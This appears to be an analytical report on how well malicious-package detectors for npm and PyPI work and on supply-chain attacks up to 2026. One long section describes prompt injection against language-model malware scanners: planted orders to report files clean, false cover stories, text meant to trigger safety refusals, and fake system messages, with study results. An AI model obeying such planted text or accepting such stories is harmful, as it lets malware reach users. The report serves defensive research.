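Registries differ, and most developers test their detectors on their own data. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 11 tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular benign npm packages. Several of the researchers had also worked on the PyPI study with the two similar packages. One tool ranks packages instead of classifying them, so its results are not comparable with the rest. The table shows a selection of the others. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only when both are high.

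| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Packj, static mode | Rules | 50.41% | 98.69% | 66.73% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
| GENIE | Rules | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| Packj, trace mode | Sandbox | 56.82% | 95.47% | 71.24% |
| SAP, decision tree | Learned features | 99.88% | 65.62% | 79.21% |
| Cerebro | Learned features | 99.23% | 58.80% | 73.85% |
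| ProfMal | Learned features | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 98.21% | 44.41% | 61.16% |
| IntelGuard | Language model | 98.24% | 93.82% | 95.98% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to how each tool infers purpose from code. In static mode, Packj flags any package that calls a sensitive function, so it catches nearly all malware but also flags about 86% of benign packages. GENIE flags a package only when data from several sensitive sources reaches the same web destination, so its alarms are almost always correct, but it misses simpler attacks. GuardDog, which falls between them, tracks data from sensitive sources to the network and ignores install scripts on a list of legitimate ones.

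The evidence a tool uses matters more than the choice of method. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI prompts the model to critique its own findings, while IntelGuard gives it examples of similar known malware from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports. The comparison may overstate IntelGuard's advantage, because those reports could describe some of the attacks in the test set and because Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description.

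The study also checked for eight types of evasion, using 53 pattern rules followed by expert review of the matches. It found none in 80.3% of the malicious packages. Where attackers used evasion, it often worked against learned features. Cerebro and two versions of SAP each caught at most 26.6% of packages with disguised text strings, while Packj in static mode caught 86%, because it looks for function calls, which the disguises left visible.

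Packages with two or three evasion techniques got past more tools than packages with one, but those with four or more were the easiest to catch. Heavy obfuscation leaves unusual patterns of its own, such as large blocks of code for decoding text.

### Detectors that failed as malware became simpler

The learned detectors did much worse on some years' malware than on others. SAP's decision tree caught 87.15% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.49% of those from 2023. ProfMal caught 90.42% of the 2021 packages and 65.93% of the 2023 packages. Cerebro caught 76.61% of the malicious packages from 2022 and 27.04% of those from 2024 and 2025.

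Malicious packages became less disguised over time. Guo and colleagues found some form of evasion in 37.8% of the malicious packages published up to 2020 and in 22.1% of those from 2024 and 2025. The share containing encoded text fell from 19.3% to 2.3%. The average number of calls to sensitive functions dropped from 12.52 per package in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023. More packages used a single command to collect information and send it out, instead of doing so in separate steps.

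Simple malware gives a detector less to measure. SAP's decision tree caught 3.2% of packages in which data collection was the only behaviour visible to it, but 79.3% of those that both collected data and sent it out. If a package sends the data from inside a command that the detector doesn't analyse, the detector misses that second behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this process concept convergence, meaning that malware's features move closer to those of benign packages until the model can't tell them apart.

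A miss of this kind is not necessarily evasion, because an attacker may write a short package to save time, without knowing that any detector exists. The falling recall therefore shows that the detectors became less useful, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers were trying to evade them.

It is also unclear how much of the decline is permanent. Guo and colleagues argue that the features themselves stopped working, because ProfMal declined in the same years as SAP despite newer training data. But they did not test this directly by retraining the detectors on recent malware, and SAP had been trained on only 102 malicious packages. Retraining did help on PyPI. When Montaruli and colleagues added packages from late 2024 to the training data, their adversarially trained detector's recall in spring 2025 rose from 70.8% to 83.3%.

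Guo and colleagues attribute GuardDog's good results on recent npm malware to its developers' rule updates. But they tested malware from every year with the same version of GuardDog, so the developers may have written some rules after seeing the newer attacks. That would be a fair reason to prefer a tool whose maintainers keep it current, but it would not show that rules written today will work on next year's malware.

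### Combining detectors

Because the tools make different mistakes, Guo and colleagues tested them in pairs. They flagged a package either when at least one tool raised an alarm or only when both did.

The best pair under the first rule was IntelGuard with a version of MalPacDetector that uses learned features. The pair classified 97.21% of all packages correctly and had an F1 of 97.02%. IntelGuard alone classified 96.32% correctly and had an F1 of 95.98%, so adding MalPacDetector raised both measures by about one percentage point. The researchers chose the best of 105 pairs using the same packages on which they measured its performance, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new packages.

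A second detector helps if it catches malware that the first one misses without adding too many false alarms. Combining two versions of SAP gained nothing because they used identical features and missed almost the same packages. GuardDog and Packj in static mode disagreed often, but mostly because of Packj's errors. GuardDog alone had missed only 647 malicious packages, and adding Packj's alerts brought about 6,000 false alarms and cut precision from 97% to 50%. Requiring both tools to flag a package worked much better, with 97.39% precision and 89.07% recall.

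Nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious, so its precision figures would not hold on a live registry. The most accurate pair of tools wrongly flagged about 2.8% of benign packages. At PyPI's 20,000 releases a week, that would be more than 500 false alarms a week. The number might be lower, because the test used popular packages, which set off more alarms than typical ones. Requiring both tools to agree is the better starting point for a registry, while a company checking a few hundred dependencies can handle the extra alarms.

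### Why GuardDog's results differ so much

GuardDog has an F1 of 93.32% in one study and a recall of 6.63% in the other. The use of different measures does not account for the gap, since a recall of 6.63% at a 1% false positive rate on MalwareBench corresponds to an F1 of about 12%.

The studies used different registries, but this can't be the main reason. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo and colleagues also ran GuardDog on PyPI packages, where it caught 6,640 malicious packages and missed 757. These counts leave out about 1,100 of the study's malicious packages. Even if GuardDog had missed all of them, its recall would still have been 78%.

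| Test | Registry | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guo and colleagues, 11 tools | npm | about 2.5% | 89.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* | PyPI | about 4.7% | 78–90% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | PyPI | 1% | 6.6% |

The threshold is a more likely cause. In the npm study, a match with any of GuardDog's rules counted as an alarm. Montaruli and colleagues compared all detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, lower than GuardDog's rate in either of the other tests. A learned model gives a finely graded score, so an operator can adjust the threshold in small steps. GuardDog's threshold has to be a whole number of matches. It found an average of only 1.57 suspicious locations in each malicious npm package, so requiring several matches would miss much of the malware.

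The data probably contributed as well. Three experts labeled the npm packages by examining the places in the code that GuardDog or a similar tool, OSSGadget, had flagged, and the researchers dropped 1,367 packages that the experts did not confirm as malicious. If some of these were malware with harmful code elsewhere, the test left out packages that GuardDog would have missed. Montaruli and colleagues used a separate collection and GuardDog version 1.7.0. Running one version on both collections at the same false positive rate would show how much each difference matters.

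GuardDog catches most known malware, but it also raises a false alarm for every 20 to 40 benign packages. It suits users who can review that many false alarms and is a poor choice for a registry that needs very few.

### How compulsory scanning might change attackers' behaviour

Guo and colleagues argue that most npm attackers did not use evasion because the registry did not scan packages before publication. Attackers had little reason to spend effort disguising code if plain malware could reach users anyway.

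This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it because it did not compare npm with a registry where scanning was compulsory. The study also included only malware that somebody had found, so it probably missed the most successful disguises. Security companies were already scanning npm after publication, but attackers may have accepted being caught within hours or days because they needed only a short time to steal passwords. In that case, slow removal would explain the lack of evasion just as well as the absence of a compulsory check does.

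Under either explanation, attackers might stop using plain malware if every upload had to pass a scanner first. Even if no attacker changed tactics, the scanner would stop much of the plain malware, so disguised packages would make up a larger share of the malware that reached users. Attackers could also adapt easily. The automated changes that Montaruli and colleagues tested reduced the best ordinary detector's recall to 24.30%, and attackers can run a public tool such as GuardDog on their own computers, revising a package until it passes.

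A compulsory check could also help attackers test their malware. If the registry rejects uploads immediately, attackers learn which versions fail without having to publish them. A registry could limit this by suspending accounts after suspicious uploads or delaying its decisions, but false alarms would then harm honest publishers more.

Attackers already show some signs of responding to checks, such as the harmless first version of the npm email tool. On PyPI, where many tools concentrate on setup.py, attackers may be moving their code to other files. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, labelled the code of 370 malicious packages by hand and found 86% of the suspicious elements in setup.py. But of the 92 packages that Montaruli and colleagues caught in spring 2025 with the 0.1% setting, only 35 had their malicious code in setup.py. The first figure counts pieces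 of code and the second counts packages, so the difference is weak evidence of a move at best.

Compulsory scanning could still be worthwhile. Many attackers are careless, and blocking their packages would protect users even if more skilled attackers adapted. Adversarial training would also make known evasion techniques less effective. But the share of npm malware that used evasion, 19.7%, is a poor guide to how much would use it if scanning were compulsory.

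npm has since changed in ways that may make this testable. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm stopped running install scripts automatically, although a new flaw still hit 1,500 packages. Install scripts were the means of attack in 72.21% of the malware that Guo and colleagues studied, and 21.2% had no malicious JavaScript in any file, only commands in the install script. In August 2026 Antipov (2026), in *Ваш код подозрителен по умолчанию* ("Your code is suspicious by default"), reported that npm had begun inspecting packages when authors upload them. The malware in the npm study dates from 2025 or earlier, so comparing it with malware published after these changes could show whether attackers now use more evasion. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the new inspections from that of the change to install scripts, which gives attackers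 a reason to rewrite their packages even if no detector would have caught them.

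## Language models as code reviewers and the text that misleads them, 2025 to 2026

IntelGuard and SocketAI, two of the npm detectors in the comparison above, use a language model to assess each package. Other security tools use language models on other kinds of file, including VirusTotal's Code Insight, which describes suspicious code in ordinary language, and a Microsoft feature that helps security teams examine files (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *ALIBI*). A language model can often identify the purpose of disguised code and explain it to an analyst, while a written rule can only show that the code matches a pattern.

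Language models also make evasion easier in one respect, because an attacker can write to the detector directly in a script's comments. Source code usually contains comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. The language model receives them along with the code. Adding a comment does not risk breaking the script, whereas some of the Windows malware that Anderson and colleagues altered stopped working.

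### How a language-model scanner works

The model is only part of the scanner. An ordinary program around it carries out four steps:

1. It collects material from the suspect file. For a package, this is usually source code. A compiled program is generally too long for a model to take in byte by byte, so the scanner sends a summary, such as the functions the program uses and the text inside it.
2. It places this material after instructions that the scanner's developers have written.
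3. It sends the instructions and the material to the model together.
4. It finds the verdict in the model's reply and blocks the file, lets it pass or refers it to a person.

*MalGuard* (2025), a study of malicious package detection on PyPI, includes the instructions its researchers gave to a language model. The instructions tell the model that it is a cybersecurity expert, ask it to look for patterns common in malware and decide whether a piece of Python code is malicious, and require an answer in JSON.

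The model receives its instructions and the suspect material as a single sequence of text, and the attacker controls much or all of the suspect material. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that the model has no dependable way to tell where the instructions end and the file begins. The scanner can put markers around the file, but an attacker can imitate the markers inside it.

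An attacker can use this weakness, or the model's other limits, to produce four different effects:

| Effect | What the attacker adds | How the scanner fails |
|---|---|---|
| False instruction | An order to the model, such as to report that the file is clean | The model obeys the order |
| False explanation | A plausible but untrue account of what the program is for | The model treats the account as evidence and gives a milder verdict |
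| Provoked refusal | Material that makes a safety filter step in | The scanner gets no verdict |
| Dilution by bulk | A large amount of harmless code | The model overlooks the malicious part or never receives it |

Strictly, prompt injection means getting a model to treat data as an instruction, so only false instructions qualify. Choi and colleagues also count false explanations, because these reach the model by the same route. The distinction matters because a model that ignores every instruction in a file may still be misled by a false explanation, trigger a filter, or miss a few lines in a very long program.

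### The first cases

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that it contained a message telling any AI model to forget its earlier instructions and reply that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued the analysis. This is the failed prompt injection mentioned earlier from MITRE's catalogue.

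Skynet looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research could only guess why the author had included the message, and thought it was badly written. The message's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a more careful attacker could do. The researchers also pointed out that some analysts let a model run commands while it examines malware. A successful instruction could then do more than change the model's verdict.

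Koi, which sells package scanning, found a similar message in the npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2. The package imitated a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code. Its message combined a deceptive instruction with a false assurance that the code was legitimate and already tested. The program stored this text but never used it, so the only plausible reader was an AI tool. When a developer installed the package, a script sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

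The package had almost 17,000 downloads when Koi described it, but the message may not have contributed to them. An automated analysis project run by OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. npm did not remove any version, and the attacker kept publishing new ones. Vulnerability databases listed only the version that OpenSSF had identified, so developers who installed the latest one got no warning. The package could therefore have survived without misleading any language model, and Koi does not know whether the message ever worked.

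No published case shows a scanner in regular use approving a malicious package because of text written to mislead it. However, as with other kinds of evasion, the successful cases are the least likely to be found.

### Misleading comments and very long files

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often such text works. The largest, described in Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), began with an attempt to deceive a scanner in use. Cloudflare uses language models to check Workers, small programs that customers run on its network, for abuse. In March 2026, its threat intelligence team was investigating customers who used Workers to run VPN and proxy services. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe.

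The team took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and added similar comments in varying numbers and languages. It then asked seven models, some fast and cheap and others their developers' best, to judge the scripts. This took 18,400 calls, an average of about 26 for each script-model pair.

| Scripts | Share that the models detected |
|---|---:|
| All, with no added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
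| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB, with or without comments | 12–18% |

A few reassuring comments thus seemed to help the attacker, while a large number made the script easier to detect. But these are averages, and the models differed widely. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after the team added 20 comments to each. Another cheap model flagged more scripts as the number of comments grew, reaching 91% with 1,000 comments. Small numbers of comments barely changed the detection rate of one leading model, but 1,000 comments raised it from 67% to 76%. The language of the comments also mattered, as one model's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher when they were in Russian.

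The effect of sparse comments may also be smaller than it appears in the table. A given number of comments makes up a smaller share of a long file than of a short one, so the sparse group probably contained many of the long files, which the models often missed anyway, and the dense group many of the short ones, which they nearly always caught. File length could explain some of the fall from 67.3% to 53.3% and some of the rise to 99%. When Cloudflare grouped the scripts by size, adding 20 comments to each script in one group raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. The cheap model's drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence that comments can mislead, because it does not depend on comparing short files with long ones.

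Cloudflare considered length more important than language. In the long scripts, a few malicious lines sat among thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries. Such a file may exceed the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so that the model never receives the malicious part. Even if the whole file fits, the model may overlook those few lines.

The experiment does not separate these two problems well. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, and the researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit. No model could have received a file over 3 MB in full, so the 12–18% figure for the largest files must include cases in which the scanner cut text before the model received it. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fitted within the window, but this figure does not show how often.

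The experiment also could not measure a false positive rate, because all 100 scripts were malicious or abusive. A model that flagged every file would have scored 100%, and the results do not show whether the models that reacted strongly to dense comments would also have flagged harmless scripts with unusual comments. The figures for sparse and dense comments exclude replies in the wrong format, although such replies can also let a script through. Cloudflare, which sells security services, did not name the seven models, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. It also inserted the comments automatically, and a skilled attacker might write more convincing ones for each script.

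The scripts came from customers who wanted to run them on Cloudflare's network, so the test did not address supply chain compromise, but its result on length may still apply there. An attacker who takes over a large, popular package can hide a few malicious lines among its existing legitimate code without adding bulk.

Disguising the code itself can also confuse language models. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, used a standard tool to scramble the structure of 40 short C functions without changing what they did. Three widely used models then became less accurate at distinguishing functions with security flaws from those without. The task did not test malware detection, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

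### False explanations

Choi and colleagues compared direct instructions with a false explanation on the same malware. They gave a language model a summary of each program's file details, imported functions and text, and asked it to label the program malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. Before any changes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs malicious, and the researchers measured the attack on these 35.

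Direct instructions to call the programs benign changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts. A cover story changed 30 of them to benign. It gave the model no orders and did not hide the functions that had made the program look suspicious, but falsely presented the program as legitimate software. The researchers then tested the same altered programs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
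|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified an altered program as benign, but they often gave a milder verdict than malicious. This can still help an attacker, because analysts usually handle the most serious alerts first and a file with a milder verdict may wait longer. Even when the verdict remained malicious, the models' stated confidence fell slightly, by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

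The table probably exaggerates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs using Gemini's original verdicts rather than each model's own. They also report that GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both before and after the change, so the cover story may not have caused some of its 25 milder verdicts.

The results also depended on the story and the malware. Three kinds of story, tested in a simpler form on Gemini, changed between 40% and 82.9% of the verdicts to benign. Gemini gave 16 benign verdicts on 40 malicious Linux programs, while the other two models rated all but a few malicious. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the story fitted the program. Many of the Linux programs resembled botnet software for small connected devices, which was harder to pass off as legitimate.

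Stricter instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. They told Gemini that an attacker might have written any text in the file and that it should verify the file's claims about itself. In a new run on the 35 Windows programs, Gemini called 29 benign with the ordinary instructions and 15, or 42.9%, with the stricter ones. The researchers tested only malicious programs, so they could not measure whether the stricter instructions would also make Gemini more likely to flag legitimate software that describes itself truthfully.

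The study gives stronger evidence of a difference between orders and explanations than of the risk to any particular product. It compared the two using the same model and the same programs, and a gap between 0 and 30 out of 35 is too large to be chance. But the researchers built the scanner themselves, and all the severe failures came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which analysts were already using in mid-2025. The two models that resisted came from other companies, so the study cannot show whether newer models are generally safer or these two companies train theirs differently.

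The altered programs also got past a conventional detector more often. Windows Defender had caught 39 of the 50 originals but missed 10 of those 39 after the change. Choi and colleagues think the added material probably disturbed the file properties that Defender checks, as the blocks of harmless data did in the tests by Demetrio and colleagues. They do not think the story's meaning affected Defender.

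In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) found that several automated reviewers gave fewer malware warnings when malicious code in add-ons for AI agents looked like careless programming. The strongest reviewers still caught most of it.

### Provoked refusals

Companies that offer language models often add safety filters that check inputs and outputs and block dangerous subjects such as weapons. In June 2026, researchers at JFrog, a software supply chain security company, found an npm package that appeared to exploit these filters. The package carried a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and its main file opened with text on a subject that filters commonly block. The text was apparently meant to make a model reviewing the file stop before it reported anything, and it did not argue that the file was safe.

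Cohen gave this file to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them: through chatbot websites, through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), inside a coding agent, and on a local computer.

| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way he tried | Blocked |
| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | As tested | Found the malware |

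The models that finished the analysis identified both the disguised malicious code and the text meant to stop them. In the blocked cases, Cohen sometimes saw part of an answer in which the model identified the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the filter replaced it with a refusal. He concluded that the model's judgement had been sound and that the filter had stopped the analysis. Gemini's results support this, because the chatbot found the malware while the API returned nothing useful, although the two may not use exactly the same model.

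A more capable model would not necessarily solve the problem, because its ability to recognise malware does not help the scanner if the filter blocks the answer. Cohen also notes that the text would probably work anywhere in the file if a filter checks the whole input at once. Putting it at the top matters more for tools that process a file in order, because they may stop before they reach any code.

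When a model refuses to assess a file, the effect on security depends on how the scanner treats the missing verdict. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model wrongly clears 5% of malicious files and gives no verdict on another 40%. A scanner that treats a missing verdict as a warning would miss 5% of the malware, while one that treats it as a pass would miss 45%. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) makes the same point without figures and recommends that scanners escalate files without a verdict instead of clearing them.

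In the experiment with misleading comments, two of the leading models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 comments. A scanner that requires replies in a fixed format may then get no usable verdict, even if the model has not mistaken the script for a safe one.

Cohen's test shows that this kind of evasion can work, but not how common it is. He tested one file, did not report how often each result recurred, and warned that the results would change as companies adjusted their filters. He also used general-purpose AI services. A commercial scanner may use different filter settings or give the model only part of a file, so the test does not show that any such product let the package through.

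Sources disagree about the purpose of the text that opens a closely related file on PyPI. StepSecurity describes it as a false instruction to ignore the code and report a clean package. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, says the text was there to trigger safety refusals. Both may be right. Schneier's blog post *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes a description that says the comment contained both fake system instructions and material that safety policies forbid. The attacker may not have cared whether the scanner returned a false verdict or none.

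SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for stealing data from Apple computers that contained 38 false system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired session. The messages were apparently meant to persuade an AI agent that its tools had failed and that it should stop its analysis. They also imitated the markers that some scanners put around suspect material. SentinelOne links the program to North Korea with high confidence. It did not report testing whether the messages worked.

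The conventional engines on VirusTotal had still not detected that program a month after its upload. These engines use static analysis and have no agent for the messages to influence, so the missed detection is not evidence that the messages worked. Apple's built-in protection, however, could recognise the exact file.

By autumn 2026 several security companies were treating these cases as a general problem. In September, ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) warned that a code scanner's refusal could help an attacker. In October, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, by Fetterman (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos, used the term "AI-analysis evasion" for malware authors' attempts to obstruct or defeat any layer of automated AI analysis.

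### Whether ordinary detection still works

Schneier quotes a text that describes the provoked refusal as "not a magical bypass against static detection", a statement that SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* attributes to researchers at Socket. They argue that pattern rules, measures of how random a file looks, and tools that analyse the structure or behaviour of code still work. They think the method mainly threatens scanners that send the start of a file straight to a language model without marking it as untrusted.

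The reasoning is sound but limited in scope. A comment's meaning does not affect whether a written rule matches or what a sandbox records. Cohen lists several warning signs in the npm package that could be detected without a language model. One was an install script in a package that claimed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and do not need to run anything during installation.

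Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six malicious releases from the PyPI attack within 30 minutes of their publication in June 2026. According to OSV, at least one of these packages contained the text meant to cause a refusal, so the text did not prevent quick detection in that case. Endor Labs and Socket both have a commercial reason to emphasise that their methods still work.

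However, even when a rule still raises an alarm, people may not act on it. PyPI's administrators found that rules can raise more false alarms than anyone has time to review. An organisation in that position might use a language model to clear the false alarms, and misleading text could then make the model clear a correct one too.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that rules catch 90% of malicious packages and that misleading text makes the model clear 40% of those. If both the rules and the model must flag a package, the scanner catches 54% (60% of 90%). If a flag from either is enough, it catches at least 90%, but someone has to deal with every false alarm from the rules. Socket's argument therefore holds for scanners in which a rule alone can block a package, and is weaker for those in which the model can override the rules.

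Text aimed at a model can also help defenders, because ordinary programs have little reason to include assurances to an AI reviewer that they are safe. Koi's scanner flagged the fake ESLint add-on because of its message, and a model that completed the analysis in Cohen's test could report the planted text as another sign of malware. But such text will become a less reliable sign as more legitimate software contains instructions for AI tools. Cloudflare already warns that these instructions could cause scanners to mistake harmless AI applications for malicious ones. A cover story is also harder to recognise than an order to ignore the code, since legitimate programs also include descriptions of what they do.

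## The part evasion played in real supply chain attacks, 2020 to 2026

Text meant to mislead AI scanners has been found in real packages, but its presence doesn't show that it helped the attacker. To judge that, one has to know how the attacker got in, which detector was in use, whether the attacker evaded it, and whether the evasion changed the outcome. Public accounts of supply chain attacks usually describe in detail how the attacker got in but contain much less about detectors, partly because victims and registries rarely publish their scan results.

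### SolarWinds, 3CX and xz

In 2020 intruders in the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, added a hidden program to its product Orion. SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it to customers as a routine update. The hidden program waited up to two weeks before acting, looked for security tools, switched some of them off, and made its traffic resemble Orion's own. Customers began installing the update in the spring, but the security company FireEye discovered the attack only in December, while investigating a breach of its own network. The signed update got the attackers into customers' networks, and evasion probably let them stay there for months. They evaded many kinds of security tool, and it is unclear whether any of these used a machine-learned model.

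The 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, began with an earlier supply chain compromise. A 3CX employee installed a trading program that attackers had tampered with, which gave the attackers the access they needed to alter 3CX's desktop app. Some customers' security products reportedly flagged the altered app days before 3CX confirmed the attack, and users took the alerts for false alarms. If so, the detectors worked, and the response was delayed because people dismissed the alerts. Package scanners carry the same risk that people will dismiss a correct alert, because so few of their alerts are correct.

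In the xz attack of 2024, someone using an invented name contributed useful work to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, for about two years, until its overworked maintainer shared control of the project. The attacker then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. Before that, the attacker had got Google's automated testing service for open-source projects to skip a check that might have exposed the code. This was evasion, but the service looks for crashes and does not classify code as malicious. The evasion also gained the attacker little, because within weeks a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins had become about half a second slower and found the malware.

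### The first Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It searches a developer's computer for passwords and access tokens. If any of them allow publishing, it releases infected versions of that developer's packages, and the people who install those versions become the next victims.

Zscaler traces the worm's first wave, in September 2025, to a fake npm site that phished maintainers' passwords and one-time login codes. The second wave, in November, also began with phishing but ran its code before a package was installed instead of afterwards. Zscaler says this wave bypassed install-time scanning. Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* adds that the November files posed as legitimate installers and were heavily obfuscated, and Zscaler puts the main file at about 480,000 lines. Neither company names a scanner that the worm got past or estimates how long the disguise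 delayed its discovery.

Another worm of the same style, SANDWORM_MODE, appeared in February 2026. SC Media reports that Socket could not tell whether it came from the same people or an imitator. The worm installed a fake tool for AI coding assistants, containing a prompt injection meant to make them hand over credentials. The assistants were not checking for malware, so the injection was a way to steal credentials, not to evade detection.

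Researchers disagree about the names of the 2026 waves. Zscaler uses "Miasma" for attacks in March and "Hades" for one in May. SecurityWeek and most other accounts use "Miasma" for a wave on npm in June and "Hades" for its branch on PyPI a few days later. The text below follows that usage. A third name, "Mini Shai-Hulud", usually refers to the May wave but sometimes to the whole 2026 series.

### A vulnerability scanner as the way in

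In March 2026 attackers used a security tool, Trivy, to distribute malicious code. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many build systems run it automatically, often with access to their stored passwords and tokens. According to Aqua Security, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in late February to steal a privileged token from Trivy's automation on GitHub, which hosts its source code. The company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub component, so projects set to use an older, trusted version received malicious code.

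Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) follows the campaign from Trivy to npm packages, then to Checkmarx's code scanner KICS, and finally to two Python packages, litellm and telnyx. Programs use litellm to call language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attackers got a publishing token through the compromised Trivy. On 24 March they released two malicious versions of litellm, and three days later two of telnyx.

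PyPI published how long each stage of its response took:

| Stage | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total, as PyPI gives it | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Users downloaded the malicious versions of litellm more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of litellm installations fetch whatever version is newest, which explains why the malware reached so many people so quickly.

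Nearly half of litellm's exposure time, and just over half of telnyx's, came after somebody had reported the malware. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 56,000 downloads of litellm came after the first report. Disguised code may slow down an administrator checking a report, but PyPI does not mention this as a cause. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically once enough trusted reporters had flagged it, but this still took longer than the quarantine of litellm.

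It is harder to explain why no one reported the malware sooner. PyPI relies on outside researchers to scan packages, and its account does not identify any scanner that examined litellm and judged it safe. The malware may have evaded a scanner, or it may have been on the registry for 79 minutes before anyone looked. Users eventually submitted 13 reports through the button PyPI had added in 2024.

Attackers used at least one security product besides Trivy this way. In May, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Checkmarx confirmed that somebody had also compromised its scanner plugin for Jenkins, a widely used build system. Such tools are valuable to attackers because of where they run and what they can read there. Neither compromise required malware to evade the tool's own analysis.

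### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes components for building websites. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that this took six minutes and involved no stolen npm tokens. The attacker combined three weaknesses, which GitLab says all belong to known classes. A misconfigured job on GitHub ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's privileges. That code tampered with stored files that the project's other jobs reused. Malicious code in a later job then read a short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory.

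The releases carried valid provenance because TanStack's real build system had produced the credential. Provenance records where a package came from, not whether its code is safe, so a signature check had nothing false to detect. No model misclassified anything at this step.

A StepSecurity researcher spotted the packages within 20 minutes. InfoQ (2026) notes that TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders, not from its own alerts. By then, all 84 versions had been available for some time. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

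Later releases came even faster. On 19 May attackers published about 314 malicious versions of data visualisation packages within six seconds, according to a count by the security company Snyk that Zscaler cites.

On 12 May the attackers had also published the worm's full source code and offered a prize to whoever used it in the largest supply chain attack. Zscaler attributes the earlier waves with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP, but considers later attributions less certain because anyone could now use the code. The waves therefore aren't good evidence that one group was steadily improving its technique.

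A later attack hit Red Hat, which makes business software based on Linux. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces it to a malicious add-on for VS Code, a code editor. The add-on compromised a GitHub account, and on 29 May an attacker used the account to insert malware into the source of 32 npm packages. As in the TanStack attack, the project's own systems then published the packages with valid provenance.

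This case comes closest to the third relation set out at the start, in which evasion on a developer's computer gives an attacker the power to publish. But Red Hat does not report whether any detector examined the add-on before the developer installed it, so there may have been no detector to evade. Harm to Red Hat's customers was limited because none of its products contained the malicious versions. The company also removes install scripts from packages before using them on its website, a protection that does not depend on recognising malware.

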